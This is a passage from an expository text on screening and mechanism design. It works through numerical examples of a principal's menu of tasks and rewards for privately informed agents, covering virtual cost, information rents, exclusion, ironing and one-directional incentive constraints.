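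With a set-up cost, participation can fail even when incentive compatibility holds. Suppose a task of size x costs type 1 3x and costs type 2 2x + 5, where type 2 pays the 5 only if it does any work. Type 1 is assigned a task of 1 for a reward of 3, and type 2 a task of 2 for a reward of 5. Both incentive conditions hold, since the set-up cost cancels when type 2 compares the two tasks. Type 1 gets 3 − 3 = 0 and participates. Type 2 would get 5 − 9 = −4, so it declines, although each extra unit costs it less than it costs type 1.

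The n² conditions reduce to 2(n − 1) reward bounds and one participation condition, or 2n − 1 in all. With three types, there are 5 conditions instead of 9, and with a hundred types, there are 199 instead of 10,000.

The participation condition counts as one more lower bound if walking away is treated as item 0, with no work and no pay. The step from item 0 to item 1 must then raise the reward by at least c_1 x_1, which is type 1's participation condition. This step has no upper bound, because the principal doesn't need to keep any type at item 0. If she wants to leave type 1 out, she can give it the item (0, 0), and the upper bound on the next step then keeps type 1 from choosing item 2. For example, to hire type 2 for a task of 2 without attracting type 1, she must pay between 4 and 6.

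### Every rising list of tasks has rewards that support it

The principal can construct rewards for any list of tasks that rises weakly with type. She sets R_1 = c_1 x_1 and then, for each later type, adds any amount between the two bounds. Such an amount always exists because c_i(x_i − x_{i−1}) is at most c_{i−1}(x_i − x_{i−1}) when the tasks rise weakly. By the theorem, the resulting menu is incentive compatible. Type 1 gets a payoff of zero, which is enough to ensure that every type participates.

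Monotone tasks are therefore necessary and sufficient for *some* suitable rewards to exist. Lecture slides from Columbia University state the same result for a continuum of types. Sinander regarded this as the substantial part of the theory. With finitely many types, the proof takes only a few lines.

It also shows that the problem with the full-information menu was its rewards. The tasks, 4.5, 5 and 5.5, rise with type, so the principal can keep them if she changes the rewards. The first increase in reward must lie between 1 and 1.5, and the second between 0.5 and 1. Rewards of 13.5, 14.5 and 15 meet these bounds, and each type then does its efficient amount of work. The principal keeps 20.25 from type 1, 20.5 from type 2 and 20.75 from type 3. When everyone took the first item, she kept 20.25 from each, so sorting the agents this way gains her very little, and the agents keep most of the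 benefit of their lower costs.

### From a few types to a continuum

With tasks of 1, 2 and 4 and a first reward of 3, the second reward can be anything from 5 to 6, and the third can be 2 to 4 above the second. Maskin and Riley point out that this freedom exists only when the number of types is finite. Each task schedule then has a continuum of reward schedules that work, even after the lowest type's payoff is set to zero, and only one of them maximises profit. With a continuum of types, the task schedule and the lowest type's payoff determine each type's reward.

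The payoff bounds show why. Suppose the cost parameters fill the whole interval from 1 to 3, and let x(c) be the task for an agent with cost c, which must not rise as c rises. Pick n equally spaced costs from the interval, a distance δ apart, and number them as usual from the costliest. A menu that works for the whole interval must also work for these n types, so adding up the payoff bounds gives

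δ(x_1 + … + x_{n−1}) ≤ U_n − U_1 ≤ δ(x_2 + … + x_n).

The two sums differ by δ(x_n − x_1), which shrinks to nothing as the types get closer together. Both are areas of rectangles that approximate the area under x(c), one from below and one from above, so the payoff difference must equal that area. The same argument for any cost c in the interval gives

U(c) = U(3) + ∫_c^3 x(s) ds,

and adding back the cost of the work gives the reward:

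R(c) = c x(c) + U(3) + ∫_c^3 x(s) ds.

Suppose x(c) = 4 − c, so that the highest-cost type does 1 unit and the lowest-cost type does 3. Suppose also that the highest-cost type's payoff is zero. The range of possible rewards for the lowest-cost type narrows as follows.

| Number of types | Distance between costs | Possible rewards for the type with cost 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 6 to 8 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 6.5 to 7.5 |
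| 21 | 0.1 | 6.9 to 7.1 |
| 201 | 0.01 | 6.99 to 7.01 |
| Continuum | none | 7 |

In the limit, the formula gives R(c) = 7.5 − c²/2. As a function of the task x, the reward rises at the rate 4 − x, which equals the cost parameter of the agent who chooses x.

The formula is also sufficient for incentive compatibility when the task schedule x never rises with cost. For any two costs c′ < c, the integral of x from c′ to c is then at least (c − c′)x(c) and at most (c − c′)x(c′). This integral is the difference between the two types' payoffs, and neither type wants the other's item when the difference lies within these bounds.

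Maskin and Riley first derive their version of the formula from the seller's most profitable menu, where each downward condition between neighbouring types holds with equality, by letting the gaps between types shrink to zero. They call this derivation "rather loose" and follow it with a lemma that covers any non-decreasing quantity schedule, profitable or not. The lemma needs no assumption about profit because, as the argument from two converging sums shows, the smallest and largest rewards have the same limit.

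The freedom disappears when there are no gaps between types; having infinitely many types is not enough. Suppose the costs fill the intervals from 1 to 1.5 and from 2.5 to 3. Within each interval, the formula fixes how the payoff changes. Across the gap, with x(c) = 4 − c, the payoff can change by any amount from 1.5 to 2.5. *Revenue-Optimal Efficient Mechanism Design with General Type Spaces* (2025) gives the corresponding theorem for mechanisms that select the efficient outcome, possibly with several agents. If an agent's possible types form a connected set, which for costs on a line means an interval, then any two incentive-compatible payment rules differ only by an amount that does not depend on the agent's own type.

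### Finite types in their own right

Most of the literature assumes a continuum of types. In *Optimal Mechanisms with Finite Agent Types*, Lovejoy (2006) suspects that this reflects the influence of the early papers more than the nature of the problems. He extends the finite analysis to any number of types, to several possibly different agents, and to general payoffs that are linear in money. He considers several forms of supermodularity, the property that the gain from a larger allocation increases with type, instead of a single assumption on costs. These allow him to replace the original problem with a more tractable one that has either fewer or more restrictions. Different combinations of assumptions justify this replacement, and many are more general than their counterparts for continuous types.

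Lovejoy also warns that the principal must consider ties when there are finitely many types. In a continuum, an agent is indifferent with probability zero. With three types, everyone of type 2 may be indifferent, as when the menu pays 3, 5 and 7. If they all took item 1, the principal would lose the work she planned for them. She can prevent this by raising the rewards slightly, so that they lie strictly inside the bounds. Rewards of 3, 5.1 and 7.2 make types 2 and 3 strictly prefer their own items.

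Francetich and Schipper obtain strict preferences in a different way. In their model, tasks and payments come in whole units, while each cost parameter is slightly below a whole number. With cost parameters of 2.9, 1.9 and 0.9 and tasks of 1, 2 and 4, the first reward must be at least 2.9, and the next two steps must be at least 1.9 and 1.8. The principal has to round these up to 3, 2 and 2. The rewards are again 3, 5 and 7, but now each type strictly prefers its own item, and type 1 strictly prefers working to leaving.

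When payments must be whole numbers, suitable rewards are also no longer guaranteed to exist. If two neighbouring types have cost parameters of 2.6 and 2.3 and their tasks differ by one unit, the reward must rise by between 2.3 and 2.6, a range that contains no whole number. In Francetich and Schipper's model, neighbouring cost parameters are exactly 1 apart, so a whole number always lies within the bounds.

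## Which menu does the principal choose?

The principal pays each type the smallest reward that makes it choose its own item, and she asks every type except the most efficient one for less than the efficient amount of work. To find this menu, she first works out the lowest rewards that support each rising list of tasks. She then compares the lists, counting those rewards as part of their cost. Rochet and Stole present this as the usual method when agents differ in one characteristic. She can take the two steps separately because her profit is the total gain minus whatever the agent gets.

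Let V(x) be the value of task x to the principal, and let p_i be the probability that the agent is of type i. In the running example, V(x) = 12x − x².

### The cheapest rewards

The reward bounds allow a range of increases at each step of the menu, and the principal always chooses the smallest. Maskin and Riley prove the equivalent result for a seller by contradiction. Suppose that in the best menu the reward rises from item i − 1 to item i by more than type i needs. The principal could then cut the reward for item i and every item above it by the same small amount δ. Only one reward step changes, and it stays within its bounds if δ is small enough, so every type still takes its own item. She saves δ on each agent of type i or higher, so the original menu was not the best one.

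A similar cut deals with type 1. If its payoff is above zero, she can lower all the rewards by δ without changing any step. In the best menu, therefore,

R_1 = c_1 x_1

R_i = R_{i−1} + c_i(x_i − x_{i−1}), for every i from 2 to n.

These constraints bind, meaning they hold with equality. Suppose the tasks are 1, 2 and 4, and the principal starts with rewards of 3, 5.5 and 8. She can cut the last two rewards by 0.5 each and then the last one by another 0.5, which leaves 3, 5 and 7. If she cut any of these further, some type would switch items or leave.

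At these rewards, every type is indifferent between its own item and its next best choice. Francetich and Schipper point out that the principal would have no best menu if agents did not break such ties in her favour, because there is no smallest extra payment when money is infinitely divisible.

### What each type earns

Under these rewards, type i's payoff exceeds type i − 1's by (c_{i−1} − c_i)x_{i−1}. This is how much less the lower type's task would cost type i. Adding up the steps from type 1 gives type i's information rent:

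U_i = (c_1 − c_2)x_1 + (c_2 − c_3)x_2 + … + (c_{i−1} − c_i)x_{i−1}.

Its reward is its cost plus this rent, R_i = c_i x_i + U_i.

A type's rent depends on the tasks of all less efficient types, not on its own. In the running example, where neighbouring types' costs differ by 1, one more unit of work for type 1 raises the rents of types 2 and 3 by 1 each. One more unit for type 2 raises only type 3's rent, and one more unit for type 3 raises no type's rent.

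### Virtual cost

The principal's expected profit is the sum over all types of

p_i [V(x_i) − c_i x_i − U_i].

Let A_k = p_{k+1} + … + p_n be the probability that the agent is more efficient than type k. The task x_k enters the rent of each of those types, always multiplied by c_k − c_{k+1}. Its total contribution to expected rent is therefore A_k(c_k − c_{k+1})x_k. Grouping the terms by task instead of by type turns expected profit into the sum of

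p_k [V(x_k) − v_k x_k], where v_k = c_k + (c_k − c_{k+1}) A_k/p_k.

v_k is type k's virtual cost, a term that Laffont and Martimort trace to Roger Myerson. It equals the type's own cost plus the rent that the principal must pay more efficient types for each unit she assigns to type k. The rent is divided by p_k because she pays it whenever the agent is a more efficient type, but gets type k's work only when the agent is type k. No type is more efficient than type n, so its virtual cost equals its actual cost.

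Each task now appears in a single term, and the principal can choose the tasks one at a time. If V is smooth and concave, she raises each task until

V′(x_k) = v_k,

or sets it to zero if even the first unit is worth less than v_k. She acts like a principal who can see the types but faces higher costs. This solves her problem as long as the resulting tasks rise with type.

The derivation also covers tasks other than an amount of ordinary work. In *Contracting for Information*, Wang (2026) applies it to a principal who hires a researcher to run an experiment. The researcher's cost is a private cost parameter multiplied by a measure of how much information the experiment yields. The incentive conditions depend only on the information cost, though experiments with the same information cost may differ greatly in value to the principal. The principal therefore assigns each type the experiment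 with the highest value after subtracting the virtual cost of the information.

For a general cost function C(x, k), the difference in marginal cost between types k and k + 1 at task x replaces c_k − c_{k+1} in the extra term.

### The best menu in the running example

Suppose the three types are equally likely. Two of them are more efficient than type 1, so its virtual cost is 3 + 1 × 2 = 5. For type 2 it is 2 + 1 × 1 = 3, and for type 3 it is 1. Setting 12 − 2x equal to the virtual cost v_k gives x = 6 − v_k/2.

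| Type | Cost | Virtual cost | Efficient task | Chosen task | Reward | Rent | Principal keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 10.5 | 0 | 19.25 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4.5 | 12.5 | 3.5 | 21.25 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 13.5 | 8 | 22.25 |

The next table gives every type's payoff from every item.

| | Item 1: task 3.5, reward 10.5 | Item 2: task 4.5, reward 12.5 | Item 3: task 5.5, reward 13.5 |
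|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 (cost 3) | 0 | −1 | −3 |
| Type 2 (cost 2) | 3.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Type 3 (cost 1) | 7 | 8 | 8 |

No type can do better by choosing another type's item, and none gets a negative payoff from its own, so all six incentive conditions and all three participation conditions hold. Types 2 and 3 are each indifferent between their own item and the one below, while every upward condition holds strictly.

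The principal would gain nothing here if she could stop agents from claiming to be more efficient than they are. Yoon proves that in revenue-maximising auctions in general, the seller likewise earns no more if bidders cannot overstate their values. He credits John Moore with the result for a single bidder.

The expected payoffs under four arrangements are:

| Arrangement | Principal | Agent | Total |
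|---|---|---|---|
| Principal sees types | 25.17 | 0 | 25.17 |
| Best menu | 20.92 | 3.83 | 24.75 |
| Efficient tasks with the cheapest rewards | 20.50 | 4.67 | 25.17 |
| Best single item, taken by all | 20.25 | 4.50 | 24.75 |

The best menu earns the principal 0.67 more than the single item. With these numbers, the whole increase comes out of the agents' share, because the total gain stays the same. The menu gets one more unit of work from type 3, one less from type 1 and the same amount from type 2, and the effects on the total cancel out. The principal still earns 4.25 less than she would if she could see each agent's type.

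### Why the principal accepts inefficient tasks

Start from the efficient tasks, 4.5, 5 and 5.5, with their cheapest rewards, and cut type 1's task by a small amount e. The total gain from employing type 1 is 9x − x², which peaks at 4.5, so the cut reduces it by only e². The rewards of types 2 and 3 both fall by e. Since each type has a probability of one third, her expected profit changes by

(2e − e²)/3,

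which is largest at e = 1. Cutting type 2's task by e costs e² and saves e on type 3 alone, so the best cut there is 0.5. Cutting type 3's task would waste valuable work and save no rent. The two cuts together add 1.25/3, or about 0.42, to her profit, which accounts for the rise from 20.50 to 20.92.

The same comparison works with other values and costs. Laffont and Martimort explain that a small cut from the efficient task has only a second-order effect on the total gain but a first-order effect on rent. Maskin and Riley show that, with any number of types, only the highest type trades the efficient amount, which economists call "no distortion at the top". Dupuit's example of roofless railway carriages fits the pattern, since the companies made third class worse so that they could charge second-class passengers more.

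The result for the top type can fail when tasks come in whole units. Francetich and Schipper find a case, with costs that are not proportional to the task, in which the most efficient type does more than the efficient amount.

The more the principal minds paying rent, the more she cuts the tasks. In Baron and Myerson's regulation model, the regulator counts a fraction α of the firm's profit as a social benefit. A unit of rent therefore costs her only 1 − α, and the extra term in virtual cost is multiplied by the same factor. In the example, the tasks would be 4, 4.75 and 5.5 with α = 0.5, and they would be efficient with α = 1.

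The rent arises because the agent knows its cost before it signs. Laffont and Martimort show that if a risk-neutral agent signs first and learns its cost later, the principal can sell it the whole project. In the example, she pays the agent 12x − x² for whatever task x it chooses and charges a fixed fee of 25.17. The agent chooses the efficient task because it receives the full value of its work, and on average it breaks even. But it loses 4.92 if it turns out to be type 1, so the arrangement requires a court that will enforce the contract even when the agent loses money. If agents already know their costs, the highest fee that all of them will accept is 20.25, the same amount the principal earns from the best single item.

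### Leaving out the costliest types

In the example, type 1's virtual cost is 2 + 1/p_1. It equals 12, the value of the first unit of work, when p_1 is 1/10. If type 1 is that rare or rarer, the principal gives it no work.

Suppose 5% of agents are of type 1 and the rest are split evenly between the other two types. The principal then offers tasks of 4.5 and 5.5 for rewards of 9 and 10. Type 2 becomes the least efficient type that works, and its rent falls to zero. Each type 1 agent could have created a gain of 20.25 by doing its efficient task, but the principal turns these agents away because offering them any work would raise the pay of the other 95%.

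Exclusion can't happen in the basic model if the first unit of work is infinitely valuable, because the principal then always wants at least a little work from every type. Laffont and Martimort note that a fixed cost changes this. Suppose an agent of any type must spend F before starting work, and the three types are again equally likely. After the extra rents, employing type 1 is worth V(x_1) − v_1 x_1 = 12.25 to the principal, so she employs it only if F is at most 12.25. It would be efficient for type 1 to work whenever F is below 20.25.

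### When the tasks come out in the right order

The principal chose each task separately, but only tasks that rise with type can be part of a working menu. Because V is concave, the tasks come out in the right order if virtual cost never rises with type:

v_1 ≥ v_2 ≥ … ≥ v_n.

Wang calls such a distribution of types regular. For three types with equal gaps between their costs, the condition takes a simple form. In the example, v_1 = 2 + 1/p_1 and v_2 = 2 + p_3/p_2, so v_1 ≥ v_2 means that

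p_2 ≥ p_1 p_3.

The other comparison, v_2 ≥ v_3, always holds. Laffont and Martimort obtain the same condition and show that it doesn't depend on the size of the gap. The condition requires that the middle type not be too rare compared with the other two. If its probability is at least 17.2%, the condition holds however the remaining probability is divided, since p_1 p_3 is largest when the outer types are equally common. If p_2 is below p_1 p_3, the tasks are in the wrong order and the principal has to pool types.

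Many papers assume the monotone hazard rate condition, which is stronger but easier to check for a known distribution. It requires A_k/p_k to fall as k rises. With equal cost gaps, the extra term in virtual cost then falls with type, as the cost itself does. But the condition isn't necessary for the tasks to be in order. With probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, the ratio A_k/p_k rises from 1 for type 1 to 1.5 for type 2, yet the virtual costs are 4, 3.5 and 1, and the tasks are still in order. Maskin and Riley's condition for a continuum of buyers likewise allows the hazard rate to move in the unhelpful direction, as long as it does so slowly enough.

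Francetich and Schipper make the still stronger assumption that the probabilities are log-concave, which for three types means p_2² ≥ p_1 p_3. They also show that when tasks come in whole units, each type has at most two optimal tasks, and these are next to each other. The running example has such a tie for every type, since the principal is indifferent between 3 and 4 units for type 1, between 4 and 5 for type 2, and between 5 and 6 for type 3. A slight change in the probabilities can break the first two ties but not the third, because type 3's virtual cost doesn't depend on the probabilities. How she resolves the ties can matter a good deal to the agents. For example, type 3's rent is 7 if she picks the smaller tasks for the other two types and 9 if she picks the larger ones.

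### When efficient types become more common

In the next table, the share of type 1 falls and the other two types remain equally common.

| Share of type 1 | Tasks | Rewards | Rents of types 2 and 3 | Expected rent | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 4, 4.5, 5.5 | 12, 13, 14 | 4 and 8.5 | 3.13 | 20.63 |
| 1/3 | 3.5, 4.5, 5.5 | 10.5, 12.5, 13.5 | 3.5 and 8 | 3.83 | 20.92 |
| 1/5 | 2.5, 4.5, 5.5 | 7.5, 11.5, 12.5 | 2.5 and 7 | 3.80 | 21.45 |
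| 1/10 | 0, 4.5, 5.5 | 0, 9, 10 | 0 and 4.5 | 2.03 | 22.73 |

As type 1 becomes rarer, the principal loses less by cutting its task and saves rent on more agents, so the rents of types 2 and 3 fall with each row. Expected rent still rises between the first two rows, because more agents belong to the types that earn rent. For two types, Laffont and Martimort find that expected rent can rise or fall. When the cost gap is small, the agent and the principal both gain on average from a larger share of efficient agents.

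The principal's expected profit never falls when probability shifts towards more efficient types. Wang's proof uses the fact that, under the best menu, the principal earns at least as much from a more efficient type as from a less efficient one. In the equal-probability example, she earns 19.25, 21.25 and 22.25 from the three types, in order of increasing efficiency, so shifting probability towards the more efficient types would raise her expected profit even if she didn't change the menu.

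Her profit is also convex in the probabilities, so she can't lose on average by learning about the mix before she posts the menu. Suppose type 1's share is either 1/10 or 1/2, with equal probability, and the other two types are always equally common. If she has to post one menu for both cases, her best expected profit is 21.01. If she learns the share first, it averages 21.68, because she can exclude type 1 when its share is 1/10 and give it 4 units of work when its share is 1/2.

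A better mix of types can raise the pay of efficient agents. Suppose the shares of types 1, 2 and 3 change from 80%, 10% and 10% to 70%, 20% and 10%. Type 1's task falls from 4.38 to 4.29, but type 2 is now common enough for the principal to want more work from it, so its task rises from 4.5 to 4.75. Type 3's rent rises from 8.88 to 9.04. Maskin and Riley give a similar example with three kinds of buyer, in which the keenest buyers pay less. For a continuum of types, they rule this out by requiring the hazard rate to be lower throughout the new distribution. The seller then charges more for each additional unit, and an employer in the same position would pay less for each additional unit of work.

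In *Designing Markets for Screening*, Kyriazis (2026) asks which mix of types would be best if someone could choose it before the principal writes her menu. In his model of a seller and buyers with a continuum of possible types, both the seller's profit and the total gain are largest when every buyer is of the highest type. The seller then has nothing to screen for and takes the whole gain. In the running example, the principal would keep 30.25 from each agent and leave it nothing. The mix that is best for the buyers contains a range of types, all of whom trade, and a positive share of the highest type. Efficient agents earn rents only if there are less efficient ones in the market, because those rents come from the tasks that the principal assigns to the types below them.

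## What happens when the principal's preferred tasks are out of order?

The principal has to give the same item to the types that are out of order. In the running example, this happens when the middle type is so rare that p_2 is below p_1 p_3.

Let the probabilities be 0.45, 0.10 and 0.45, so p_2 is less than p_1 p_3, which is about 0.20. Type 2's own cost is 2, but each unit it does raises the pay of type 3, which is 4.5 times as common. Its virtual cost is therefore 2 + 4.5 = 6.5, higher than type 1's. The next table shows the task the principal would choose for each type separately, with rewards that make each downward condition between neighbours hold with equality.

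| Type | Probability | Virtual cost | Preferred task | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 4.22 | 3.89 | 11.67 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 6.5 | 2.75 | 9.39 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 1 | 5.5 | 12.14 |

These items give the types the following payoffs.

| | Item 1: task 3.89, reward 11.67 | Item 2: task 2.75, reward 9.39 | Item 3: task 5.5, reward 12.14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 (cost 3) | 0 | 1.14 | −4.36 |
| Type 2 (cost 2) | 3.89 | 3.89 | 1.14 |
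| Type 3 (cost 1) | 7.78 | 6.64 | 6.64 |

Type 1 prefers item 2 to its own, and type 3 prefers item 1. If every agent took the item meant for it, the principal would earn 21.17 on average. Because some don't, she earns 17.77, less than the 20.25 she could get from a single item. The formulas for virtual cost and rewards produce numbers even when the tasks are out of order, so she has to check the order before she posts the menu.

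### Merging neighbours

When V is strictly concave and costs are proportional to the task, the principal can repair the list as follows.

1. Find two neighbouring types of which the more efficient has the higher virtual cost.
2. Merge them into one group. Its probability is the sum of theirs, and its virtual cost is their average, weighted by probability.
3. Treat the group as a single type and repeat until virtual cost never rises with type.
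4. Give everyone in a group the task at which V′(x) equals the group's virtual cost, or no work if even the first unit is worth less than that. Then set the rewards by the downward conditions, as before.

In the example, types 1 and 2 merge into a group with probability 0.55 and virtual cost

(0.45 × 4.22 + 0.10 × 6.5)/0.55 = 4.64.

Types 1 and 2 share a task of 3.68 units, for a reward of 11.05. Type 3 still does 5.5 units, but its reward is now 12.86. All nine conditions hold, and the principal earns 21.07, only 0.11 less than the unattainable 21.17.

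To see why merging is right, suppose the best list gave type 2 strictly more work than type 1. If type 1's task were below 3.89, the principal could gain by raising it slightly. If it were 3.89 or more, type 2's task would be above the 2.75 she prefers, and she could gain by lowering type 2's task slightly. Small changes like these keep the tasks in order, so the two tasks must be equal in the best list. The principal then chooses one number x for both types, and her profit from them depends only on their total probability and their average virtual cost. This leaves a problem of the same form with one type fewer, so the same argument applies again.

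Merging two types can create a new violation. With four types, cost parameters of 4, 3, 2 and 1, and probabilities of 0.40, 0.20, 0.05 and 0.35, the virtual costs are 5.5, 5, 9 and 1. At first, only types 2 and 3 are out of order. But their probability-weighted average is 5.8, which is above type 1's 5.5, so type 1 has to join the group. All three types end up with a task of 3.19, although types 1 and 2 were initially in the right order.

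In the three-type example, the group's virtual cost simplifies to 3 + 2 × 0.45/0.55, which is the virtual cost of a single type with a cost of 3 and a probability of 0.55. Type 2's own cost drops out because the principal must pay everyone in the group enough for its least efficient member. If type 2's cost were 2.5, for example, the menu would be the same.

A group's virtual cost is therefore never below the actual cost of any of its members, so pooling never makes a type do more than its efficient amount of work. The most efficient type always has the lowest virtual cost, so it never joins a group and still does the efficient amount.

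### Ironing a curve

Economists call this repair ironing. It goes back to Myerson's *Optimal Auction Design* (1981), which considers a seller with one object and several possible buyers. Ironing is usually presented with a graph. Brown University's *Non-regular Distributions & Ironing* (2025) starts from a seller's revenue curve and replaces it with the smallest concave function that lies on or above it.

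For a principal who buys work, the corresponding curve shows costs. Let Q_k be the probability that the agent is of type k or higher. If she wants one more unit from all of these types, she has to pay each of them c_k for it, so the unit costs her c_k Q_k on average. In the example, the curve joins these points:

| Who does the unit | Probability | Expected cost of the unit |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 |
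| Type 3 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Types 2 and 3 | 0.55 | 1.10 |
| All types | 1 | 3 |

The slopes of the three segments are 1, 6.5 and 4.22, the virtual costs of types 3, 2 and 1. The slopes should rise from left to right, but the third is lower than the second. Ironing replaces the last two segments with a straight line from the second point to the fourth. The slope of that line is 2.55/0.55 = 4.64, the same average that merging produced.

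Maskin and Riley solve the same problem for a continuum of buyers. If the seller's preferred quantity dips over some range of types, the best schedule assigns one shared quantity to a group of types that starts before the dip and ends after it, as the group of three did in the four-type example. The preferred quantity equals the shared quantity at both ends of the group, and the schedule follows the preferred quantities outside it. A small change in the shared quantity has no effect on the average profit from buyers in the group.

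The pooled group can be small. In one of their examples, buyers' types v run from 0 to 1, and the share with a type below v is v(7 − 9v + 4v²)/2. Types near 3/4 are therefore rare, which puts the virtual values out of order. The virtual value, the seller's counterpart of virtual cost, is 1/4 at v = 1/2, 5/8 and 3/4. If a buyer of type v who already has q will pay v − q per unit for a little more, and production is free, the seller pools everyone between 1/2 and 3/4, or 6.25% of buyers, at a quantity of 1/4. Maskin and Riley note that virtual values also get out of order if buyers are concentrated tightly enough around one value while the range of possible values stays the same.

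The principal can average virtual costs only once because each type's virtual cost is the same at every task. With a general cost function C(x, i), the extra rent per unit depends on the task, so the principal must find a shared task at which the average effect of one more unit is zero. *Ironing without control* (Toikka, 2011) extends Myerson's technique to such cases, provided the virtual surplus (the gain from a type's task minus the rents it creates) is weakly concave in the task or suitably separable in task and type.

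### Choosing who does each unit

The principal can avoid ironing by asking which types should do each unit of work, rather than how much work each type should do. Nöldeke and Samuelson (2004), in *Decomposable Principal-Agent Problems*, develop this approach from earlier work on pricing by Goldman, Leland and Sibley, and prove that it is equivalent to the usual one.

Because tasks must rise with type, if type k does a certain unit, so do all higher types. The principal pays each of them c_k for it, just enough for type k to do it. Her expected profit on the unit is therefore

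Q_k [V′(x) − c_k],

where x is the number of units already done. She picks the k that makes this largest, separately for every x. In the example V′(x) = 12 − 2x, and her options are:

| Units already done | Value of a little more | All types do it | Types 2 and 3 do it | Only type 3 does it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 2.20 | 2.25 |
| 3.5 | 5 | 2 | 1.65 | 1.80 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 1.10 | 1.35 |
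| 5 | 2 | −1 | 0 | 0.45 |

The principal wants every type to work at first and only type 3 to work later. She switches at 3.68 units, where the two options earn her the same. Having only types 2 and 3 work is never the best option, so type 2 stops where type 1 stops. The resulting schedule pays 3 per unit up to 3.68 units and 1 per unit from there to 5.5, which gives the same two rewards as before, 11.05 and 12.86.

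This always produces tasks in the right order here, because the principal wants fewer types to do a unit that is worth less to her. The argument does not depend on the probabilities. In Nöldeke and Samuelson's model, which has a continuum of types, the corresponding condition is that virtual surplus is strictly concave in the task. The usual method requires virtual surplus to satisfy a single-crossing condition of its own, and rare middle types violate that condition. Nöldeke and Samuelson's method also explains the averaging rule. At the quantity where a pool forms, the principal is indifferent between two cut-off types, and setting the two profits equal gives V′(x) = 4.64.

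### If agents can hide ability but not fake it

In the broken menu, type 1 wanted the item meant for a more efficient type, and type 3 wanted the item meant for a less efficient one. Some principals can prevent the first kind of deviation directly. Krähmer and Strausz (2024), in *Unidirectional incentive compatibility*, give the example of an employer who uses a proficiency test to expose applicants who exaggerate their productivity. A firm that understates its costs to win a contract may likewise expose itself by going bankrupt.

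If agents can take only their own item or that of a less efficient type, the upward conditions disappear and the downward ones remain. One item per type is still enough, because if type 3 can pass for type 2, and type 2 for type 1, then type 3 can pass for type 1. Yoon relies on a condition of this kind from Green and Laffont.

Any list of tasks then becomes feasible. The principal can pay each type enough to keep its own item, and the reward won't attract less efficient types because they can't take that item.

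The principal's required pay follows from Yoon's bound for tasks in any order, which counts the largest task so far at each step up the list. These running maxima, called the upper envelope of the list, never fall, even where the tasks do. Krähmer and Strausz prove the same bound for a continuum of types, with an integral in place of the sum. Because the bound is only a minimum, the task schedule does not determine how pay changes from type to type, although it does when agents can misreport in both directions.

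In the example, the tasks are 3.89, 2.75 and 5.5, and the envelope stays at 3.89 when the task falls to 2.75. Type 2's rent must be at least 3.89 and type 3's at least 7.78, the rent type 3 could get from item 1. The rewards are 11.67, 9.39 and 13.28. With these rewards, the menu works as long as the test keeps type 1 from choosing item 2.

But it earns the principal only 20.66, less than the 21.07 from the pooled menu, which needs no test. Type 3's rent depends on the larger of the first two tasks, so cutting type 2's task below type 1's loses useful work from type 2 without reducing type 3's rent. If the principal raises type 2's task back to 3.89, her profit rises to 21.04, and if she then lowers both tasks together to 3.68, it rises to 21.07.

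### Why the principal usually gains nothing

Krähmer and Strausz generalize this. They assume that every type has the same outside option and that efficient tasks rise with type, as they do whenever a unit of work is worth the same whoever does it.

The best list never gives a type more than its efficient task, because cutting the excess would increase the total gain without increasing any rent. Suppose the list has a dip, where one type does less than a less efficient type. The larger task is no more than the efficient task for the less efficient type, so it is also no more than the efficient task for the type in the dip. Raising the smaller task to match the larger one therefore increases the total gain. This doesn't change the envelope or the rents, so the best list has no dips.

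When the tasks are in order and the rewards are as low as the downward conditions allow, the upward conditions also hold. The principal ends up with the same menu as when agents could misreport in both directions, but she now puts the tasks in order because it is more profitable, not because feasibility requires it.

The result has a longer history. Moore (1983), in *Global Incentive Constraints in Auction Design*, studied a seller who faces one risk-averse buyer with finitely many possible values. According to Krähmer and Strausz, Moore solved the problem with incentive constraints in one direction only, then used an assumption about risk preferences to show that the other constraints held too. Maskin and Riley, in their paper on auctions, say that Moore did without their condition on the density of types but needed somewhat stronger conditions on preferences. Celik (2006), in *Mechanism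 Design with Weaker Incentive Compatibility Constraints*, studied an agent who can understate productivity but not overstate it. In that model, the one-directional and standard solutions generally differ, but Celik found a sufficient condition for them to coincide, which doesn't depend on the distribution of types. Krähmer and Strausz describe this condition as the requirement that efficient tasks rise with type, and they confirm the result for a continuum of types.

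Auctions with several bidders need a different proof. If the seller raises one bidder's chance of winning to remove a dip, another bidder's chance must fall, so the change may leave the seller worse off. Moore pointed out this difficulty and left the question open. Yoon answers it with linear programming duality, which pairs a maximisation problem with a minimisation problem. Every feasible solution to the minimisation problem gives an upper bound on the maximum.

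The idea is easier to follow with one agent. Under one-directional misreporting, expected rent in the example is

0.55 x_1 + 0.45 max(x_1, x_2).

The larger of two numbers is at least as large as any weighted average of them. Replacing the maximum with an average can therefore only understate the rent, so the resulting profit is an upper bound on what the principal can earn. The bound is tightest with weights of about 41% on x_1 and 59% on x_2. Charging the rent to the two tasks in these proportions raises each type's virtual cost to 4.64, and the best task for each is then 3.68. This gives a bound of 21.07. The pooled menu earns exactly that, so no menu can do better, whether or not its tasks are in order.

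Yoon's proof finds such weights for any finite number of types and any number of bidders. It adds a price for the object at each combination of bidders' values, because only one bidder can have it. The weights come from ironing the standard problem, and two properties of ironing guarantee that they exist. The weights are never negative because a pooled virtual value is never above the actual value of any bidder type in the pool, and they add up correctly because the highest type is never pooled. Yoon leaves the case of continuous types to future research.

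In the standard problem, then, a principal should pay nothing for a test that exposes faked ability. But a test that exposes hidden ability can be worth paying for. Krähmer and Strausz observe that if agents can't take the item of a less efficient type, the principal can have the efficient tasks and pay no rent. The full-information menu already meets every upward condition. With the probabilities used here, that menu would earn her 25.23, so such a test would be worth up to 4.16 per agent.

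### When out-of-order tasks do pay

The argument fails if the value of the work depends on who does it, because efficient tasks may then fall as type rises. In the example with three equally likely types, suppose type 2's work is of lower quality and is worth 6x − x² to the principal, while the other types' work is still worth 12x − x². The efficient tasks for types 1, 2 and 3 are then 4.5, 2 and 5.5.

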